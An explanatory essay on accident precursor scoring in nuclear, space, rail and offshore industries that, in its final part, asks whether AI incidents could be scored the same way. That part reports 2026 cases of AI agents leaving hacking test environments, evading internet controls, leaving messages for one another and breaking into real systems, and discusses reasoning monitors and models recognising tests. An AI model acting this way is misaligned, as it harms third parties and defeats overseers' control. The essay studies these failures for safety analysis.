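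Switzerland adds up precursor scores separately for each plant and year. The rules are in *Probabilistic Safety Analysis (PSA)* (2015), a guideline from the Swiss nuclear regulator, ENSI. The operator calculates a score equivalent to the NRC's ΔCDP for each period when equipment is unavailable, and a CCDP for each unplanned reactor shutdown, then adds them all up for the year.

Unlike the NRC, the Swiss score planned maintenance and tests, and they have no minimum score. Under Swiss limits, planned work should not raise the core damage frequency above 1 in 10,000 per year, and its scores should total less than 5 in 10 million over a year. A plant with a normal frequency of 1 in 100,000 per year could therefore spend only about two days a year at 1 in 10,000.

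The Swiss total leaves out the normal risk when all the equipment is available, so it is not an estimate of the plant's accident frequency. It is better suited than the NRC's yearly counts to tracking a trend. An operator that changes its risk model enough to affect the results must recalculate the totals for at least the past five years.

### Swiss scores and the international event scale

ENSI also uses the scores to rate individual events on the International Nuclear Event Scale (INES):

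| Increase in core damage probability | INES level |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 or more, but less than 1 | 3 |
| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 | 2 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 |
| 1 in 100,000,000 to 1 in 1,000,000 | 0 |

*Probabilistische Sicherheitsanalyse (PSA)* (2025), from the Swiss regulator ENSI, explains the width of the bands in the Swiss rating scale. Most Swiss events at level 0 had scores between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a million, so ENSI made each higher band span the same factor of 100. The score supplements an ordinary engineering assessment and can raise an event's rating. On the Swiss scale, the Davis-Besse corrosion and the Duane Arnold windstorm would both be level 2, although the first scored more than seven times as high.

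Wheatley and colleagues used this table in reverse. They had no CCDPs for most events outside the United States, so they estimated them from the INES levels and added them up by region:

| Region | Reactor-years | Events at level 0 or 1 | Events at level 3 or above | Estimated core damage frequency per 1,000 reactor-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States since 1980 | 3,440 | 245 | 7 | 0.06 |
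| Northern and western Europe, and Canada | 5,500 | 86 | 7 | 0.11 |
| Japan, South Korea and India | 2,800 | 57 | 12 | 0.14, plus 1.21 from the 2011 tsunami |
| Eastern Europe, including Russia | 2,300 | 12 | 15 | 0.48, plus 0.43 from Chernobyl |

Wheatley and colleagues acknowledge that these estimates are very rough outside the United States. Eastern Europe had 14 events at level 3 or above, apart from Chernobyl. They would contribute 0.06 per 1,000 reactor-years if each scored 1 in 100, the bottom of the level 3 band, and about 6 if each scored close to 1.

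The counts of minor events also look incomplete. They show more serious events than minor ones at eastern European reactors, and 14 times as many minor events per reactor-year at American reactors. Both are hard to believe. Missing minor events would not change the frequency much, but the imbalance suggests that the regions reported or collected events differently.

### NASA's anomaly grades

NASA began developing its own version in 2007, starting from the NRC's program. The kinds of anomaly that destroyed the Space Shuttles Challenger and Columbia had occurred repeatedly on earlier flights. NASA's *Accident Precursor Analysis Handbook* (2011) cites the accident investigations' finding that the agency had not recognised how dangerous those anomalies were.

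The main inputs are anomalies, or unexpected behaviour, because complete failures of spacecraft equipment are rare. In three trial sessions between November 2007 and April 2009, Shuttle engineers and risk analysts assessed more than 150 of them. Maggio, Groen and colleagues, in *Development of NASA's Accident Precursor Analysis Process*, describe the steps:

1. Identify the physical mechanism behind the anomaly.
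2. Ask whether the same mechanism could act elsewhere in the vehicle or do more damage.
3. Define a failure that would be serious, such as a leak above a certain rate.
4. Judge how likely the mechanism is to cause that failure.
5. Judge how likely the failure is to have severe consequences, such as the loss of the crew or vehicle.

The last two judgements serve as weights. The team uses them, along with the quality of the evidence, to decide whether to take no further action, watch for a trend, or send the problem to be studied with a risk model. This process gives each anomaly a priority but does not estimate how often Shuttles would be lost.

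NASA needed this change partly because its existing risk model did not cover every anomaly. In the first session, the team checked one problem against the risk model and found that the scenario was missing because earlier analysts had dismissed it as too improbable. The team recommended reconsidering it. *An Accident Precursor Analysis Process Tailored for NASA Space Systems* (Groen, Stamatelatos and colleagues, 2010) treats such differences between the model and the real system as the main sign of an underestimated risk.

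The second step covers a weakness in the NRC's scoring, which usually takes the size of a leak, flood or earthquake as given.

The teams also required at least two types of evidence to rate something unlikely, and they did not allow past flights as proof that a failure would not happen. Otherwise, each safe return would have made a familiar fault look more acceptable. The NRC's rule of treating successes as luck serves a similar purpose.

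By the third session, simple screening rules were eliminating about 70 percent of the anomalies. The share of the remaining anomalies sent for risk modelling fell from 20 percent in the first two sessions to 5 percent. Maggio and colleagues attribute this partly to new inspections and repairs in orbit, which had made damage to the heat shield seem less dangerous. The team still chose to track that damage because the new measures were not yet fully proven.

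The Shuttle flew ten more times after the third session, without an accident, and retired in July 2011. At the program's overall rate of two vehicles lost in 135 flights, the chance of ten flights without a loss was about 86 percent, so those flights provide almost no evidence about whether the grades were right.

### The British railways' precursor model

British railways have many more minor events to count, and they combine them into a single measure of risk. RSSB, the industry's safety body, developed the Precursor Indicator Model about two decades ago to estimate the risk of collisions, derailments, train fires and trains striking vehicles at level crossings. RSSB's *Network Rail and risk groups use PIM to track train accident risk* reports 60 precursors, 44 of which are updated from the industry's reporting system. The precursors include trains passing red signals, objects on the line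 and failures of structures.

The weights reflect how often each kind of precursor leads to an accident and how much harm the accident does. Collier, in *Regional risk monitoring with the Precursor Indicator Model*, explains that one death counts as much as ten major injuries. An example with invented numbers shows how the parts combine:

| Precursor | Events in a year | Chance of an accident | Average harm, in equivalent deaths | Contribution |
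|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train passes a red signal | 250 | 1 in 5,000 | 4 | 0.2 |
| Landslip reaches the track | 40 | 1 in 400 | 2 | 0.2 |
| Total | | | | 0.4 |

If trains travelled 400 million miles that year, the risk would be 0.001 equivalent deaths per million train miles. If traffic grew by 10 percent while the number of events stayed the same, the risk per mile would fall by about 9 percent.

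This calculation needs much less engineering detail than a CCDP because the weights come largely from each category's past record. RSSB calibrates the model against a broader model of railway risk. But an average weight can understate the risk of an unusually dangerous event, and it can become outdated if the safeguards change.

Managers use the results to compare regions and decide which precursors need attention. In 2015 the industry used the model to help choose safety measures. According to Engineering X's *A systems approach to reducing train accident risk*, no single category dominated the risk, so the strategy was to make many small improvements. The rail regulator, ORR, uses the model alongside figures for actual harm, but warns that both kinds of measure are limited because they are based on outcomes.

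No well-known study tests the model against later accidents, and fatal train accidents are too rare in Britain to test it quickly. The derailment at Carmont in Scotland on August 12, 2020, killed three people. Heavy rain had washed stones onto the track from a drain that a contractor had not built as designed. A national count of washouts could not reveal that faulty drain, although it could show that this kind of accident was possible.

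### Norway's offshore indicators

Norway's petroleum regulator has published yearly risk indicators for offshore platforms since 2001. The inputs include gas and oil leaks above 0.1 kilograms per second, losses of well control, ships on a collision course and structural damage to platforms. Operators report these events whether or not anyone is hurt.

Analysts give each type of event a weight based on how many deaths it could be expected to cause, allowing for the chance that it would develop into a major accident. They assess the most serious events individually. They add up the weighted events and adjust the total for hours worked offshore. For ships on a collision course, they also have to account for changes in radar monitoring, since better coverage detects more ships.

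The regulator uses the total as an index of whether major-accident risk is rising or falling, not as a forecast of deaths. A single event can dominate the index. In November 2004, gas blew out through the seabed beneath the Snorre A platform. Nobody died, but the gas could have ignited under a platform with more than 200 people on board, so the event raised that year's index considerably.

Norway has not lost a platform in a major accident since the indicators began, which is encouraging but leaves little data to test them against. The deadliest accident in its offshore industry since then was a helicopter crash near Turøy on April 29, 2016, which killed all 13 people on board. The platform index was not meant to cover helicopter risk, which the regulator tracks separately. Even the helicopter indicators could hardly have predicted the crash, because a fatigue crack had grown inside a gear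 without setting off the monitoring system. The clearest warning was a similar gearbox failure that killed 16 people off Scotland in 2009.

### What an accident frequency requires

The programs that produce a meaningful total share several conditions, although some meet them better than others:

- **A defined catastrophe.** Core damage gives every reactor event the same endpoint. The railway and offshore programs achieve something similar by converting different accidents into deaths or equivalent deaths.
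- **Compulsory reporting.** Sattison considers the nuclear industry uniquely well placed because the law already required reports, the NRC had inspectors at every plant, and the penalties for not reporting were severe. British regulations also require the railways to report broken rails and several other precursors even if no accident follows.
- **A measure of exposure.** Without reactor-years, train miles or working hours, analysts cannot distinguish a safer industry from a smaller one.
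- **A tested model of the safeguards.** Analysts need to know how often an event of each kind would become an accident. The NRC itself sometimes lacked a suitable model. For 1990 its analysts listed 28 precursors, but set aside 53 other potentially significant events because they were impractical to analyse or the reports lacked information.
- **Equipment and methods that stay similar for years.** If either changes too quickly, old events become a poor guide to current risk. Sattison thought that the NRC's own methods had changed too much for its reports to show an overall risk trend.

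A program that fails to meet one of these conditions can still rank events usefully. Without a complete risk model, NASA could compare anomalies, but it could not have added their grades to estimate how often a Shuttle would be lost.

### Chemical plants

The chemical industry had more of these gaps. In the late 1980s, Roger Cooke, Louis Goossens and colleagues in the Netherlands examined whether the NRC's method could work in that industry. Cooke and Goossens set out the case in a 1990 paper, *The accident sequence precursor methodology for the European post-Seveso era*. Seveso is the Italian town near which a 1976 dioxin release led to European rules on major chemical hazards.

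Those rules required countries to report major accidents to the European Commission. Precursor analysis also needs records of small failures, such as a relief valve that fails a test, but companies usually kept those records themselves and had commercial and legal reasons not to share them. Analysts cannot use a database of mostly accidents to work out how often the same faults occurred without causing an accident.

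The plants also had less in common with one another than reactors do. A chlorine plant, an oil refinery and a fertiliser store have different accidents and different safeguards, so analysts would need many separate models. An average over the combined plant-years of all three would not describe any of them. An average for a single type of plant would be more meaningful, but it would be based on fewer events.

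The Dutch work does not seem to have led to a permanent European program that publishes an accident frequency from precursor scores. A company with good records and a risk model of its own plant can still score its faults and decide which to fix first. That requires much less data than estimating an industry-wide frequency.

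## Whether minor AI failures could be scored the same way

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) have a problem much like the one the NRC had in the 1970s. The worst accidents people fear from AI have not happened, but smaller failures are fairly common. Scoring these failures would require event reports, a measure of exposure, a defined catastrophe, a model of the safeguards, and measured failure rates. AI developers have some reports and a few failure rates, but very little of the rest.

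### Agents that left their tests

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task in many steps, for instance by writing and running code. Developers test how well agents can hack by giving them a fictional target in an isolated computer environment and asking them to find a hidden piece of information. In 2026 several developers disclosed that agents had left these test environments and entered real systems.

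Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026) describes how Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations during six test runs. The company had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with an outside testing firm had left a connection open. The most serious incident exposed passwords and a database with several hundred rows of live data. By publication, Anthropic had reached two of the organisations, and neither had noticed the break-in.

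The three models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 continued in all four of its runs, although its written reasoning showed that it had recognised that the system was real. Claude Mythos 5 considered that it might be on the real internet, then wrongly concluded that it was in a simulation. An unreleased research model stopped once it worked out that its target was real.

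OpenAI's agents, by contrast, got past controls meant to keep them off the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they also left messages for one another in a shared software store, which separate test runs should not have been able to do. In July 2026 they entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own research network. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers, and that Meta has also disclosed a break-in by its models during testing.

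In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board and also saw some forbidden internet access. In early July, the agents' activity crashed the software store, but the people leading the response did not know about the message board. They closed the gaps they had found and rebuilt the store. By July 8, agents were back on the internet, and within days they were inside Hugging Face's systems.

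OpenAI describes two smaller failures, both unsanctioned actions by one of its models in tests run by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. In one, the model set up an attack on its test target through the public internet, but the attack failed. A precursor program would mostly collect events like this one.

### Incident databases and reporting laws

Anthropic found its incidents only because OpenAI's disclosure led it to search its old test records. Public collections of AI failures rely mostly on the news, so they would not have revealed these incidents. The best-known collection, the AI Incident Database, covers "harms or near harms" and accepts submissions from anyone. It added 466 incidents between August 2025 and July 2026, according to the numbering in Atherton (2025), in *AI Incident Roundup*, and Atherton (2026).

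That total partly reflects how the editors spent their time. The latest batch includes a cluster of reports from Kosovo and other reports that editors found by going through older news. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that processes news articles automatically. In November 2026 the monitor listed about 18,900 incidents and hazards, more than ten times as many as the database had in July.

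Most of the entries are also the wrong kind of event for this purpose. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*, which classifies the database's entries, lists only 2 percent as occurring before a system's release, the stage at which the 2026 agents escaped. It classifies 51 percent as intentional, and the most common purpose of the systems involved is making deepfake videos. Deepfake scams do harm, but they are rarely precursors to a larger accident.

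Automatic classification also introduces errors. The OECD's *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026), a machine-written entry, mentions breaches at Hugging Face and another company, but then states that no direct harm has occurred and no agent left OpenAI's network.

Mandatory reporting could fill some of these gaps, but the new laws mostly require reports only after harm has occurred. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) compares how they define incidents. The European Union's AI Act defines a "serious incident" by its results, such as a death, serious damage to property or an irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Article 73 sets reporting deadlines of 2 to 15 days. The definition excludes near misses, so a European precursor program that relied on these reports would have almost nothing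 but accidents to study. The Dutch researchers who studied chemical plants in the 1980s had the same problem.

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced models, goes a little further. Most of its "critical safety incidents" also require an injury, a death or some other catastrophic harm, but one category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, even if no harm results. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Developers have 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger.

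Anthropic's three incidents seem to fall outside this definition because they injured nobody and the company found no deliberate attempt to escape. OpenAI's incident is a closer case because its agents got around controls, but lawyers could argue over whether they used deception. NRC rules, by comparison, require a plant operator to report the loss of a whole safety system even if nothing else happens.

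Reports under SB 53 may also contain too little information to score, as some reactor reports did. The law firm Goodwin (2025) lists their contents as the date, the reasons the incident qualifies and a short, plain statement of what happened. Developers may amend a report when they learn more, according to the text of the law on CounselStack, and the state's Office of Emergency Services must review each one. CalMatters (2025) reports that the public cannot obtain the reports through records requests. From 2027 the state must publish anonymised yearly summaries, according to the security company ObjectSecurity. Outside researchers could count incidents from these summaries but probably could not score them.

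The same law gives analysts another possible channel. Cal OES's California Cybersecurity Integration Center accepts confidential summaries of developers' own assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) says that large developers must send a summary every three months unless they set a different reasonable schedule. A developer that scored its internal incidents could include the results in these summaries.

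Sidhu and colleagues find no widely adopted system for collecting AI near misses. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) proposes that each organisation using AI set one up, with easy reporting, protected ways to raise concerns and a set routine for turning reports into new tests and rules. OpenAI's experience especially supports the last two parts. Someone noticed the agents' messages in May, but the information did not reach the people who needed it in July.

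### Exposure and the choice of endpoint

Booth (2026), writing in *TIME*, reports that the AI Incident Database's count of incidents grew by 50 percent a year from 2022 to 2024. Use of AI also grew very fast, so the count cannot show whether an hour of use became more or less dangerous.

Anthropic's review is unusual in giving a denominator, 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet. Three incidents give a rate of about 2 per 100,000 runs, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 0.4 to 6. But the company does not say how many runs actually had an open connection. If only 1,000 did, the rate in those runs was 3 per 1,000. OpenAI's account gives no total of runs or agent-hours.

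A run is also a poor unit if some runs are much more dangerous than others. OpenAI's agents were working on 898 hacking tasks, including 198 that none of the company's models had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely as any other to come up there. Agents that used a very large amount of computing on their reasoning were also responsible for most of the activity. Counting agent-hours instead of runs would capture some of this difference, but analysts would still need separate rates for easy and apparently impossible tasks, just as the NRC distinguishes between a running reactor and one that is shut down.

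SB 53 offers a possible threshold for the catastrophe itself. It defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. This is clear enough to count, but it measures harm, whereas core damage is a condition of the reactor that may or may not hurt anyone.

An AI equivalent of core damage would be a state of the computer systems, such as an agent running on machines that its developer cannot shut off. Analysts could then study how agents reach that state without predicting what happens afterwards. They would need a different endpoint for other dangers, such as a model that helps someone build a weapon.

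### Trying to score the 2026 incidents

If Anthropic's incidents were scored this way, the network that was meant to be closed but was open would get a failure probability of 1. The company's usual monitoring and its classifiers, which screen a model's inputs and outputs, would also get a 1, because Anthropic runs these tests without them. The company says these safeguards would have blocked the behaviour.

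The next safeguard, the model's own training, stopped one of six runs. Four of the five it failed to stop involved the same model on the same task, so a failure probability of 5 in 6 would mean very little.

Continuing the calculation would require the chance that staff at Anthropic or the victim would have noticed in time, the chance that the agent would have reached a more dangerous target, such as a hospital or power company, and the chance that it would then have caused a catastrophe. Anthropic's disclosure explains in detail what went wrong but gives none of these probabilities, so anyone scoring the incident would have to make them up.

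OpenAI measured some of its safeguards after the incident. Giving its models the instructions and surrounding software used in ChatGPT could reduce their tendency to break into infrastructure during these tests by more than a factor of 100. That is a large effect, but the failure rate is still unknown, because a hundredfold drop could be from 1 in 2 to 1 in 200 or from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000.

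OpenAI also found that its current monitor, which reads a model's written reasoning, would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But while reviewing the incident, the company had improved its monitoring for the kinds of behaviour it found there, so this result is weak evidence of how often the monitor would miss something new.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) shows how test results could become part of an estimate of the risk from people misusing an AI model. Testers measure how long it takes to find a way around the model's safeguards. The developer combines this with an estimate, based mostly on judgement, of how many people would be willing to spend that much time, and compares the resulting risk with the risk if nobody had the model.

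### An example with three safeguards

Suppose a developer has 20 incidents a year in which an agent gains access it should not have. An incident becomes a catastrophe only if three safeguards all fail: the model's training, a monitor and an automatic shutdown. Each fails 1 time in 10. If they fail independently, the expected number of catastrophes is 20 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.02 a year, or one every 50 years. If they always fail together, it is 20 × 0.1 = 2 a year.

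Between these extremes, some failures have a shared cause that disables all three safeguards and the rest are independent:

| Share of each safeguard's failures with a shared cause | Incidents a year with one safeguard failed | With two failed | With all three failed (catastrophe) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9 | 0.5 | 0.02 |
| One in ten | 4.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Half | 2.7 | 0.15 | 1.0 |
| All | 0 | 0 | 2.0 |

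A developer that recorded the state of every safeguard in every incident could soon rule out the last row. After one year with five single failures, it would know that the safeguards do not always fail together.

The first two rows would be much harder to tell apart. They have almost the same numbers of single and double failures, but the second has ten times as many catastrophes. Because the rows differ mostly in events that everyone hopes will never happen, an analyst would have to look for shared causes directly, by asking what could disable all three safeguards at once.

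The table multiplies the number of incidents by a fixed chance of catastrophe. Scoring each incident by which safeguards had failed, and then adding the scores, would count some of the risk twice, as the early reactor estimates did.

### Forecasting rare behaviour from small tests

Developers can measure some failure rates before they have a complete model of the safeguards. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) addresses the difference in scale between testing and public use. A developer may test a model on a thousand questions and see no harmful answers, but the public may then ask it billions.

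A model can give a different answer each time it gets the same question, so a question that produced a safe answer once might produce a harmful one in a thousand tries. The method uses the chance of a harmful answer, called the question's elicitation probability. This works as a measure of near misses because two questions that both got safe answers can have very different probabilities.

The risk comes mostly from the few questions with the highest probabilities. Jones and colleagues found that these grow in a regular way as the number of questions rises. If p is the highest probability one would expect among n questions, then −log p shrinks by about the same factor each time n grows tenfold. With invented numbers:

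| Number of questions | Highest chance of a harmful answer | −log₁₀ p | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 million | 8 | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 4 | Measured |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 | 2 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10 | 1 | Forecast |

The team converted each probability p into a score, −log(−log p), and fitted a straight line to the ten highest scores in the test. The line relates a score to the logarithm of the share of questions that score higher.

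Tiny probabilities matter at a large enough scale. If question i has probability pᵢ of getting a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer across n questions is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). For 100,000 questions that each have a 1 in 100,000 chance, that is 63 percent.

The team tested the method on Claude models, using questions meant to extract instructions for making 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. When the team used 900 questions to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across a wider range of test sizes and models, 72 percent of forecasts were that close. The method's forecasts were too low about a third of the time, compared with nearly three-quarters of the time for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

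In a second experiment, on power-seeking and avoiding being switched off, Claude answered multiple-choice questions under thousands of different sets of instructions. Forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 5 percentage points on average. A model may behave differently as an agent than it does in a multiple-choice test.

Jones and colleagues made forecasts for at most a thousand times as many questions as they tested, and they assumed that both sets came from the same source. But people who want harmful answers will change their questions when the first ones fail. The method also covers only one branch of an event tree. It could estimate how often a model's training fails to prevent a harmful answer, but not whether a monitor would catch the answer or whether anyone could use it.

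### Risk models that rely on expert judgement

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) looks at the whole path from an AI system to harm. It argues that analysts cannot calculate an AI system's failure rate from its parts, as they can for a pump or a power line, because nobody can divide a neural network into components with known failure rates.

Assessors using their framework work through four categories: the system's abilities, its knowledge, what it has access to, and which parts of society it could affect. For each item, they imagine that it reaches its highest plausible level while everything else stays the same, and ask what new harm becomes possible. They consider harm both from a system that performs a dangerous task competently and from one that makes mistakes. They then trace the steps to the harm, forwards from the system and backwards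 from the damage, and write down their assumptions. A workbook combines the results into a report card.

The likelihoods are broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, because there are no long failure records to base them on. This limits what analysts can calculate. If three steps each have a probability within a tenfold range, their product can lie anywhere in a thousandfold range. That is much wider than the factor of 90 between the WASH-1400 estimate and the upper end of the 1982 precursor estimate, which seemed impossible to reconcile.

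*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), from the research organisation SaferAI, gives numerical estimates of cyberattack risk using nine models, each for one kind of attacker and target. The expected yearly damage is the number of attackers × yearly attacks per attacker × chance of success × damage per successful attack. For example, if 100 groups each make 10 attacks a year, with a 5 percent chance of success and $200,000 of damage per success, the expected damage is $10 million. If AI let each group make 15 attacks with an 8 percent chance of success, the total would be $24 million.

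To estimate how much AI changes each factor, the team asked experts what it would mean for attackers if an AI system could solve particular tasks in two hacking benchmarks. Nine human experts answered for the risk model of ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses, and language models playing the part of experts answered for the other eight risk models. In seven of the nine risk models, the AI systems of late 2025 raised the estimated damage.

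The team could compare the language models' estimates with those of human experts on the ransomware model. Their probability estimates were within 6 percent of the human ones on average. Their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70 percent lower, and the estimated increases in total risk could differ by more than a factor of ten. In the two risk models where AI appeared to reduce the risk, part of the drop occurred because the language models gave narrower ranges than the original estimates, which lowered the averages.

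Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. They also had trouble finding data on failed attacks, because attackers rarely publish anything and victims can report only what they detect. The Oak Ridge team similarly had trouble finding data on pumps that started when they should.

None of these projects scores actual incidents. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop of 22 experts, found that near misses and precursors that might help check such models are "not well documented". Until they are, analysts can test a model's consistency but not its accuracy.

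### Arguments against transferring the method

AI models change much faster than reactors. Oak Ridge could combine eleven years of pump failures because the pumps of 1979 were much like those of 1969. Anthropic's three incidents happened within about four months, but they involved three models that reacted differently. OpenAI has since locked away the model that did most of the damage, so its failure rate would not apply to any model in use.

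Faster testing makes up for some of this. About 3,000 tests without a failure are enough to show, with 95 percent confidence, that a safeguard fails less than 1 time in 1,000. Reactors took a decade to accumulate the about 5,500 demands used in the estimate for backup feedwater. An AI developer could probably run that many short tests in a few days.

Unlike a pump, however, a model can sometimes recognise a test. If a model recognised 90 percent of tests and behaved perfectly in them, but misbehaved 1 time in 100 otherwise, the tests would show a failure rate of 1 in 1,000. That is a tenth of the true rate, and running more tests would not correct it. A model can also mistake a real situation for a test, as Mythos 5 did when it took the real internet for a simulation. In both cases, the failure rate depends on what the model concludes about its situation, which testers do not fully control.

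Failures of AI safeguards also share causes. OpenAI's decision to run its tests with reduced protection removed the usual instructions, the classifiers and the reasoning monitor together. The message board let agents in separate runs pass on what they had discovered, so the initiating events were not independent either. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) criticises the popular "Swiss cheese" picture of accidents, in which random holes in successive safeguards happen to line up. It argues that the holes depend on how people design and organise the system.

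Event trees can handle shared causes if analysts know about them, but the data required grow quickly. A model with five uncertain quantities has ten pairs that might be related, and one with ten has 45. Jackson and colleagues report that most current AI risk models assume independence, usually without a good reason.

A more basic objection is that AI agents look for new routes when one is closed, while cooling water in a reactor does not. OpenAI's staff closed one route to the internet, and agents had found another by July 8. Wisakanto and colleagues expect this of advanced AI in general, since a system can discover ways to fail that no one has diagrammed. Closing a path that accounts for half of the estimated risk may therefore reduce the true risk by much less than half.

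Some feared catastrophes have no agreed diagram to start from. Cyberattacks have a standard catalogue of steps, which SaferAI used, but Jackson and colleagues know of no equivalent for a loss of human control over AI. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) considered event trees and fault trees for that danger but instead chose methods that look for unsafe instructions within a system of controls, or for danger that builds gradually through ordinary work without any single failure. A catastrophe that arrives all at once, like the flood at Fukushima Daiichi, might also leave no minor events to score.

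### What scoring could still do

Early reactor data were also sparse. The 1982 study had only one accident to work with, but it still drew attention to sequences that risk assessments had missed. This is a fair answer to the objection that AI has too little data, but a weaker one to the objection that AI lacks defined accident sequences, because Oak Ridge could build on the event trees in WASH-1400 and everyone already agreed that core damage was the outcome to avoid.

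Ranking incidents is much less demanding than estimating a frequency. NASA's teams ranked Shuttle anomalies without a complete risk model, and a developer could do the same with its agents' incidents. For example, Anthropic's incident in which the research model stopped by itself had a working safeguard that the Opus 4.7 runs lacked. Other things being equal, the Opus runs should rank as more serious, and they also exposed the live data. Jackson and colleagues make a similar point about whole risk models, since two models can give different estimates of the expected damage and still identify the same safety measure as the most helpful.

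Such a ranking could still be wrong. Oak Ridge and INPO disagreed widely about individual reactor events, even though they had far better information about pumps than anyone has about monitors. A developer that ranks its own incidents also has a reason to rank the embarrassing ones low, so someone outside the company would need to check the ranking. Anthropic is arranging for METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, to review its three incidents with access to all the transcripts. METR and Redwood Research have already published a separate investigation of the OpenAI incident.

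Scoring would also show which safeguards nobody has measured. Jackson and colleagues consider this useful even before a model produces any numbers. In June 2026, an analyst drawing an event tree for OpenAI's hacking tests would have needed a failure probability for the monitor that reads the agents' reasoning. The analyst would have had to check how the monitor performed and would have found that it was not running during those tests.
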